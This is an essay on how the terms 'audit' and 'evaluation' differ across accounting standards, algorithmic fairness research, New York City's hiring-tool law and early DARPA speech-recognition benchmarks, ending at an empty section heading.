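# Why Frontier AI Safety Speaks of Evaluations Rather Than Audits

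## What an audit promises and what an evaluation reports

Two groups examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems from outside the companies that build them. Researchers who check algorithms for discrimination call this work auditing, while people who test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, call it evaluation. Much of their work is similar, since both groups feed inputs to a system, record the outputs and count the failures.

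Still, "audit" implies more than "evaluation." Anyone can evaluate a model, in any way and for any reason. In professions that depend on audits, a qualified and independent party examines whether something meets stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on.

### What auditors mean by an audit

That definition draws on texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants.

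ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers the checking of management systems, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are requirements, such as those in a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, makes findings of conformity or nonconformity, and draws a conclusion from all the findings together. By this definition every audit includes an evaluation, and the other parts of the process distinguish the two.

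Accountants use the wider term assurance for justified confidence, given to outsiders, that a claim is true or that something meets a standard. An audit is one way to provide it. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial figures, an assurance engagement needs at least three parties. A responsible party answers for the subject being examined, a practitioner examines it, and intended users rely on the result. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one. A developer that hires a tester and keeps the report to itself has therefore bought something closer to consulting than to assurance.

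In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner (often the company) measures something and states the result, and the practitioner examines whether that statement is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. Both could work for AI. A developer might publish a test score for an auditor to check, or the auditor might run the test.

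### Four features

Independence, auditor standards, criteria and legal effect separate an audit in this strict sense from looser ways of examining a system.

Auditors can be independent without coming from outside the organization they audit. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, sets the minimum requirement that auditors not be responsible for what they audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), the previous edition, called for independence from the audited activity "wherever practicable" and for freedom from bias and conflicts of interest in all cases. ISO therefore counts internal audits as audits. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how a company can create some independence internally, with a team that reports to the board of directors and is separate from senior management. Outsiders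 have more reason to trust a third party, such as a certification body or a regulator, than an internal team.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) says that professional codes judge independence by personal and financial ties, and treat it as a yes-or-no finding. It proposes grading independence instead, partly because the evidence in an audit of AI agents usually comes from the system under audit, as logs and reports that the agent or its provider could alter. Evaluators of AI models more broadly also depend on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. An examiner with no financial tie to a developer may therefore still depend on it for all access and evidence, which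 a test of only money and relationships would miss.

**Auditor standards** govern the examiner. IAASB requires the person who leads an assurance job to follow the accountants' code of ethics, or rules at least as demanding, and to belong to a firm with a system of quality control. The leader must also have extensive training in assurance and know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, and keeps that responsibility even when using outside experts. People who are not accountants can claim to follow the standard only if equally demanding rules apply to them. ISO adds a duty of professional care, which has become slightly stricter. Under the 2018 edition, auditors were to take care in proportion to the importance of the task; under the 2026 edition, they are to take care regardless of its importance.

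Some industries go further and prescribe auditors' training. In American aviation, for example, third-party auditors must complete a course in a specific aerospace quality standard, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems as integrated wholes. In the AI audits it reviewed, people in more than ten roles did the work, and several actors shared responsibility in over two-thirds of cases. Nobody licenses AI auditors as a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party checks on leading developers, based on deep access to non-public information, and lists credible oversight of the auditors among the things such a regime would still need.

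**Criteria** are the rules, standards or commitments against which the auditor judges. IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. If the criteria fail these tests and nobody can fix them, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. IAASB defines criteria as "benchmarks", which to accountants are standards for what is acceptable, but AI researchers use the word for a set of test questions, which may not specify an acceptable score.

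**Legal effect** concerns who may rely on the conclusion and what follows if it is wrong. The professional standards do not settle this. A practitioner can restrict a report to specific readers, but IAASB warns that the absence of a restriction does not by itself mean the practitioner owes a legal responsibility to any particular reader. That depends on the case and the jurisdiction. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, advises members to accept an assurance job only where they can identify a typical user, such as an investor. Without one, the practitioner may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit the purpose, and must also consider the duty of care. An audit thus exposes the examiner to possible liability, the extent of which is for the courts to determine.

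The conclusion can also offer one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

Under the IAASB's framework, practitioners whose report is not an assurance report should avoid using "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately, so as not to confuse readers. Accountants also use "audit" narrowly among themselves. The IAASB's auditing standards concern historical financial information, so an accountant who gave a full opinion on an AI model would probably call the job an assurance engagement. A computer scientist, however, can call any test an audit without breaching a professional rule.

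### Evaluation, benchmark, red-teaming

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. They distinguish it from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and use "assessment" for work that involves either or both. An evaluation, often shortened to "eval", requires none of the four features of an audit. The developer's own staff can run one without holding a qualification or setting a pass mark, and nobody has to rely on the result.

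A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. It requires only part of one feature of an audit, the criterion. The scoring rule determines which answers are right, but not how many right answers are too few or too many.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. AI developers borrowed the practice from the military and computer security. It requires at most some idea of what would count as misbehaviour. A red team can show that a failure exists, but finding none is only weak evidence that there are none, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another week, might have succeeded.

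All three can acquire the missing features. For example, an outside body can run a benchmark under professional rules and against a published threshold. But the terms differ in what an examiner must have to use them.

### A biology test, with invented numbers

Suppose a tester asks a new model 300 hard biology questions, and it answers 216 (72%) correctly. All numbers in this example are invented.

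This is already a complete evaluation. The tester can report the score, the model version, the prompts, whether the model could search the web, and whether the developer had switched off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the questions are a fair sample from a larger pool, the tester can also report a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 77%. If a panel of biologists averaged 60% on the same questions, the report should include that too. A reader still does not know whether the developer should release the model, and the tester has made no claim about it.

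Accountants call work that stops at reporting findings "agreed-upon procedures". Under XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400 Agreed-upon Procedures Engagements* (2021), New Zealand's version of the international standard, client and practitioner agree on a list of procedures, the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual findings, and the readers draw their own conclusions. The standard classes this as "not an audit, review or other assurance engagement". The report must state that the practitioner makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. Independence is optional, but the report must make clear whether any independence rules applied. An outside evaluator of AI does similar work, but may lack the code of ethics and quality-management system that the accountant works under.

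An audit would also need a criterion. Suppose the developer had published a safety policy before the test, promising to add safeguards to any model that scores 75% or more on these questions. At 72%, the model would not trigger that promise. But a model whose true rate across the whole pool was exactly 75% would still score 216 or lower about one time in eight. An auditor who wanted to give reasonable assurance would hardly accept that risk, and might ask for a longer test. With 3,000 questions and the same 72%, the risk would drop to roughly one in ten thousand. Alternatively, the auditor might offer only limited assurance.

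The auditor also has to examine the criterion itself. This includes checking whether written questions are relevant to whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and whether the developer chose 75% before it had any idea of the score. If the threshold is irrelevant or rigged, a competent auditor should refuse to give an opinion against it, however well the tester ran the questions. This may be the hardest of the additions for AI, because it requires agreement on how much capability is too much, which more careful testing does not produce.

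The other features add more familiar work. The examiner cannot be the team that built the model or its safeguards, and should not have a stake in the developer's success. The examiner also needs access to the developer's records, which hold the evidence that the tested model is the one the developer will release. Whoever signs the report needs training in assurance, some knowledge of biology or a biologist to consult, and enforced professional rules to work under. The signed report gives a conclusion ("the model fell below the developer's published threshold") to identifiable readers, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, and sets terms for how far they may rely on it. If the examiner was careless and one of those readers loses money, a court may have to decide whether the examiner owed that reader anything.

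An auditor could more easily satisfy much of the formal definition by giving assurance only on the claim that the model scored 72%, after checking the logs and rerunning part of the test. This would make the figure more trustworthy, but it would help almost nobody because it would have no bearing on whether to release the model.

### How usage varies

Few writers on AI hold to definitions this strict. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines an audit as an organisation's formal, systematic evaluation of a model, made up of smaller evaluations such as benchmarks and red-teaming. On this usage a developer can audit its own model. The paper scores 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by third parties, from 0 to 2 for how fully each disclosed its context. The average was 0.86, but it was 0.15 for process integrity, which covers how the company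 chose its examiners and who paid them, and 0.35 for the examiners' access and resources. The scores rest on the researchers' own reading and measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Even so, readers of most of these reports had little means of judging the examiners' independence.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reverses the hierarchy and treats bias auditing as one kind of evaluation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) calls the whole process "assurance" rather than "audit", on the grounds that "audit" has retrospective and punitive overtones and suggests an inspection that follows outside scrutiny or failure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* finds that "auditing agentic AI" refers to two separate practices. In one, independent reviewers examine an organisation's AI agents. In the other, assurance departments use their own AI agents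 to test the organisation's controls.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* defends the strict sense of "audit", which requires independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and examination of system-level risks at the level of the system. The AI audits it reviewed met only the last condition, which was required for inclusion in the review. It concludes that they "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

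Schuett's comparison of financial and model audits shows why the looser use of "audit" matters. In a financial audit, a firm like KPMG evaluates whether a company has prepared its accounts according to a recognised accounting standard. In a model audit, an organisation like METR, a research group that tests AI models, might evaluate a model against a list of realistic tasks. An accounting standard specifies what proper accounts look like, but a list of tasks doesn't specify how many of them a model may complete before someone should worry. Schuett acknowledges in a footnote that METR does not see itself as an auditor, but he counts it as one because OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned it to evaluate their models.

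## How fairness research came to speak of audits, 2014 to 2023

Fairness researchers first took the word "audit" from a field experiment, not from accounting. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the experiment in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the same kind of experiment on the algorithms of internet platforms. They pointed out that this "audit study" is distinct from a financial audit, although the word has a similar dictionary meaning in both.

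### Matched applicants

In an audit study, researchers present landlords or employers with applicants who differ only in a trait that should not affect the decision, usually race or sex. In a common version, they send each employer one of two equivalent CVs, chosen at random, with the name Emily or Lakisha to signal a white or a Black applicant. Suppose that 30 of 100 employers invite Emily to an interview and 20 of another 100 invite Lakisha (invented numbers). Because the CVs are otherwise equivalent, only the name and luck can explain the gap. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than one time in ten, so a real study would need more employers.

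Researchers can run such a test by post or e-mail, or they can hire "testers" to view a flat or apply for a job in person, which can reveal how people are treated face to face. But any two testers differ in more than their race, and critics sometimes allege that researchers who expect discrimination subtly help to produce it.

The employers and landlords never consent, and they spend time on applicants who do not exist. Scholars have accepted this because they consider the evidence important enough to justify the deception, but the tolerance has limits. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University, researching customer service, sent New York restaurants a made-up story of food poisoning. His dean called the project "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

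Lawyers bring audit studies of discrimination as evidence in court, a practical use that the restaurant letters lacked. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, by Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, describes housing audits as a way to enforce the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. According to Sandvig and colleagues, the legal setting explains why researchers assign applicants by coin toss and often report plain percentages.

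### From landlords to platforms

Sandvig and colleagues' paper opens with an example that predates the web. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents came to use to book flights on many airlines. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and arranged the ranking so that American's own flights often came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. When Congress asked about this, the company's president replied that the preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required the operator of every reservation system to tell anyone who asked how the system ranked flights.

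Nobody had imposed a similar duty on search engines or video sites by 2014, so outsiders who suspected them of discrimination had to experiment. Latanya Sweeney had already done so in 2013. According to lecture slides from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, she found that a search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than one for a white-sounding name to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest record.

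As audits moved online, their subject shifted from whole markets to particular companies. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. Online markets are more concentrated. Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries, so an audit of search engines there was in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues, who described five designs for such audits, expected the work to resemble investigative reporting, with a named target that would fight back.

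In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm's code and reads it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading the code also may not reveal discrimination, which can arise from the combination of code and data. Reddit, a discussion site, had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

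In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or have them share their searches and results. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but people misremember, and without random assignment it is hard to say what caused a difference. In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries and records the answers. Scraping also lacks random assignment and could break the platform's terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A lawyer had advised one of the paper's four researchers that such scraping was almost certainly illegal.

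The sock puppet audit is closest to the original housing study. Programs pose as users who differ in one characteristic, and the researcher compares what the platform shows them. Asplund and colleagues later used this method on online housing markets. The method carries the same legal risk as scraping, and a platform could also complain that the false accounts harm it. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay or recruit real people to carry out set tasks, which they called a crowdsourced or collaborative audit. They found it absurd that the law seemed to allow this but forbid a program from posing as a user.

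They also conceded that calling a user survey an audit might be "stretching a point", and they wrote that no "accounting standard" for algorithms yet existed against which to judge a platform's behaviour. They hoped that audits would force a discussion of how society wants algorithms to behave. Unlike financial audits, which apply an existing standard, the audits they proposed would come first and might lead to agreement on one.

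### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial services that label photographed faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its service Face++. All three companies offered public demonstrations. None reported in its documentation how its service scored on existing tests of this task.

Those tests would have revealed little about darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats and because their populations have mostly dark or mostly light skin. A dermatologist assigned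 each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker women made up 21.3% of the new collection, compared with 4.4% and 7.4% of the older ones.

In April and May 2017 the three services misclassified the following percentages of faces:

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
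|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column might have thought any of these services was good enough. Dividing the faces only by skin type or only by sex would also have understated the problem, because darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors.

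Photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution than those from Europe, which could have explained some of the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members had the widest range of skin types. There, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. They did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the companies' training data lacked.

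Nearly every term in this field fits Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru called their set of faces a benchmark, wrote that they "evaluated" the classifiers, and headed the main part of the paper "Commercial Gender Classification Audit". By the professional definition it was an evaluation, because it set no limit on the acceptable gap between groups. Error rates were 35% for one group and under 1% for another, so few readers needed a limit to judge the gap too large.

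### What the companies did next

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same faces through the services again in August 2018. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies had released new versions that narrowed the gaps between men and women and between darker and lighter faces. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Microsoft's error rate for darker women, originally 20.8%, was therefore at most about 3%, while the rates for IBM and Face++, originally near 35%, could still have been as high as 17%.

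Raji and Buolamwini also tested services from two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker women, compared with 8.7% of all faces. Kairos's misclassified 22.5% of darker women and 6.6% of all faces. The error rates for darker women were similar to those of the three named companies a year earlier.

This is good evidence that public naming led the companies to improve, though weaker than an experiment would provide. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they too may have improved, from a worse start. The named companies also knew by then which faces the researchers would use, and better scores on portraits of politicians don't guarantee equal gains on blurry photographs from a street camera. Still, the named companies changed their products within months, although they answered to no regulator on this point and the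 auditors had neither a contract with them nor legal power over them.

### Audits inside the company

The other source of the word is engineering and finance. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) wrote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for people who wanted to examine a system from within the company before its release. Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Google among its partners, and her eight co-authors, including Gebru, worked at Google.

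"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" (2020) adopts the engineering body IEEE's definition of an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, standards, plans and similar requirements. This is close to ISO's definition and far from the social-science sense of the word, in which researchers send employers fictitious CVs to test for discrimination. The paper draws its methods from industries with decades of auditing experience. From aerospace it takes design checklists, the tracing of each feature back to the requirement behind it, and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list in advance how a design could fail. From medical devices it takes the design history file, a running record that lets an inspector reconstruct how a company made its decisions. It also takes a warning from finance, where auditors kept to manual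 procedures and audited "around the computer" after companies computerised their accounts in the 1950s. Companies built controls into the systems themselves only after a corporate scandal in the 1970s.

The framework is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit team determines what the product is for and which principles it must satisfy, then maps who is building it and who has a stake in it. The team collects the documents that the developers should have kept, tests the system, and compares the results with the principles from the first stage. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report. The findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

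Raji and colleagues had a practical reason for auditing from inside the company. Outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, not its training data or earlier versions, and they tend to arrive after the product has already hurt someone. But internal auditors are less independent because the company employs them, even though they are separate from the engineers. Their criteria are also weaker, because they judge the product against the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues cited a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published such principles, and acknowledged the criticism that the principles are vague and provide little accountability.

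By the early 2020s, "audit" could mean either a test of a product by outsiders who hadn't asked permission or a review by employees before launch. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which Raji co-wrote, covered both by defining an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. It classed auditors as "external" only if they had no contract with the company they examined, and as "internal" if the company hired them. By that usage, a firm like KPMG, which accountants regard as the model of an external auditor, would be internal.

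### Why the word fitted, and how far

Fairness researchers could easily speak of audits because discrimination law already supplied some of the standards an audit needs. In American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a court may disagree, but it gives an examiner a number to compare results with. The 75% threshold in the last section's invented biology test was not based on any comparable rule.

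Someone auditing a hiring tool also does not have to guess what kind of harm to look for, because legislators have already listed race and sex among the grounds on which an employer may not discriminate. Outsiders could also reach the systems they wanted to test. A researcher needs no one's permission to send a CV or type a name into a search engine, and Buolamwini and Gebru could submit portraits to services that were on sale. Researchers who used automated tools ran a legal risk, but companies could not easily keep outsiders away from products they were selling to the public.

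Most of these studies still met the professional meaning of "audit" only in part. The researchers were often more independent than an accountant, since the company neither chose nor paid them. But they were subject to almost no auditor standards. They held no licence to audit, and no professional body could discipline them for careless work. Each team chose its own methods and, outside employment and housing, usually its own criteria too. Their conclusions had no legal effect unless somebody took them to court or a regulator acted on them. Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, found that only some led to the accountability the researchers wanted. Supplying the missing parts would require a law, such as the one New York City passed.

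### New York writes the word into law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) quotes the department's summary, under which employers may not use a tool "unless the tool has been subject to a bias audit within one year". The employer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

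For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which would have been evidence of adverse impact under the rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, the kind of breakdown that Gender Shades had made familiar.

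The calculation leaves out candidates who did not state their sex or race. Suppose another 25 people in the example applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 / 125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 65 / 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. The published 0.8 is compatible with both. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many candidates were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could in principle have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume every missing candidate belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing candidates resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

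Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, points out that the law does not mention the four-fifths rule, although it requires auditors to calculate the numbers to which an investigator would apply that rule. Under the law, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might help someone sue under them.

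The rules specify almost as little about how auditors should work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found the effects in the 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. Under the rules, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the most successful one. The rules let auditors use test data when an employer had too little data, and one auditor had produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of candidates,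 and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a failing result.

### What employers published

In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance*. They searched the websites of 391 employers for a bias audit or a notice to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers had checked the results and written to the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

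The researchers could not conclude that the many employers without a public audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions that people reached by other means. Employers judge for themselves whether this describes how they hire, so two companies can use the same software and disagree about whether the law covers them. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes itself exempt, has never heard of the law, or has an audit and is keeping it private. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

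The published audits were favorable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But auditors told the same research group in a companion study that, in their experience, many tools, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing, because the fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more.

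Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits in a later, larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since one audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. But the later figure suggests that the first employers to publish were not typical. Neither study can establish whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers should have published.

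The law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, according to *Null Compliance*, so enforcement depended on complaints from job seekers, who could rarely tell whether an employer was using a tool. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work on the law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. This was closer to an audit in the strict sense than much of what the law had produced, since a public auditor checked an agency against its legal duties and published a conclusion. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,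 NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the department has committed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They advise employers to expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from it.

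## How machine learning came to measure itself by shared tests, 1987 to 2021

People who built AI systems called checking them "evaluation" long before fairness researchers borrowed the word "audit". From 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had rival teams run their speech-recognition programs on the same recordings and compared how many words each got wrong. DARPA wanted to know which method worked best and whether the research it funded was making progress. It could not tell from the test whether any of the programs was good enough to use.

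### Research on trust

For about thirty years before that, AI researchers in America had rarely had to show measured results. Koch and Peterson (2024), drawing on 45 interviews and archives in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how DARPA gave large grants to a few universities, starting with $2.2 million to MIT in 1963, and asked for little in return. Many of its programme managers could not follow the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, these managers judged a project by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented it, and by how other grant-holders in the room reacted. A language researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) similarly recalled that the performance metric for a demonstration was "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

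Speech recognition had by then lost most of its funding. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, published a letter comparing the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson largely blame his criticism for the lack of funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

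Handwriting recognition researchers had already found an easy way to test each other's claims. Around 1960 several laboratories had published methods for reading hand-printed characters, but only the inventors had tried them. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, recount how Highleyman and Kamentsky, two Bell Labs researchers, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other people's methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got only 19.6% of the new characters right.

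Bledsoe and Browning may still have reported their results accurately, since their method could have worked on the characters they had and failed on other people's handwriting. Anyone hoping to use the method would need to know about such a failure. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, and warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his. Using the same data, Bledsoe developed his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split of a dataset into training and test parts.

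### The tests of March 1987

Accounts differ on who brought this approach to DARPA. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager who in 1985 proposed competitions on unseen data with the grant as the prize. They say Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, then organised the first one. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne, who restarted the funding by emphasising evaluation. They add that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

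Teams from Carnegie Mellon University and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, took part in the first round. The National Bureau of Standards refereed. It became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988 and much later hosted the US government's AI safety institute. Pallett (1987) wrote the bureau's rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*.

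Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences about the management of naval ships. The organisers released about half of the recordings for the teams to build their systems and reserved the rest for tests. The bureau had meant to use 1,200 test sentences for each of two versions of the task, one for systems adjusted to a particular speaker and one for systems that had to work for any speaker. Computers were too slow for that, so it cut each set to 100. For the version with unfamiliar speakers, it chose seven men and three women, with ten sentences each, and had another laboratory check the candidates for unusual voices. It sent the test recordings to the teams in the last week of February, with results due at a meeting in March.

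The teams also had to recognise live speech. Three visitors came to each site, put on the same model of headset that Texas Instruments had used, and read 30 sentences aloud. For two of them, the system was supposed to recognise each sentence before they read the next. After half an hour it had usually processed three to five sentences.

Pallett forbade the teams to improve their scores by running the test sentences repeatedly. But he allowed them to reuse the sentences to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm, and conceded that so much reuse amounted to training on the test. The bureau set the test in this first round but did not fully control it. BBN, one of the two contestants, had written the 2,200 sentences from which the test sentences came. Both teams had the complete list, and some of the grammars they used had been fitted to it. Each team also scored its own output with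 its own software and sent the data to the bureau afterwards.

BBN's system was a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds are likely to follow one another and which words they probably belong to. Carnegie Mellon's used hand-written rules. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system narrowly won, to everyone's surprise. The test was too small for a narrow win to mean much. The 100 sentences from unfamiliar speakers contained 836 words, so a system that got 90% of them right would have had a standard error of about one percentage point, and more if its errors clustered on a few difficult speakers. The following year five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won decisively. A BBN scientist told Koch and Peterson that linguists who cared about theory had until then dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

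### How to count a wrong word

The usual measure in these contests became the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording, the program produces its own transcript, and scoring software lines up the two:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | send | the | second | ship | to | the | gulf | today | |
| Program | send | the | second | chip | to | | gulf | today | please |
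| Error | | | | substitution | | deletion | | | insertion |

The word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the person's transcript. Here that is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. For a whole test, the referee adds up the errors in all the recordings and divides by the total number of words.

The result depends on how the software lines up the words. Counting "ship" as a deletion and "chip" as an insertion would have given four errors instead of three. NIST's early software avoided this by assigning a penalty of 4 to each substitution and 3 to each insertion or deletion, then choosing the alignment with the lowest total. A substitution therefore always had a lower penalty than a deletion plus an insertion, which totaled 6.

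The choice of measure matters too. In 1987 the teams had to report the percentage of words they recognised correctly, but not their rate of insertions. By that measure the program above recognised six of eight words, or 75%, and the stray "please" did not lower its score. The word error rate counts insertions, so it can exceed 100%, as when a program transcribes "yes" as "guess I should" and makes three errors on one word.

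The measure is crude, as researchers knew from the start. It gives mistaking "ship" for "chip" the same weight as dropping "the". But it let anyone compare two programs without understanding how either worked or relying on the people who had built them.

### The common task framework

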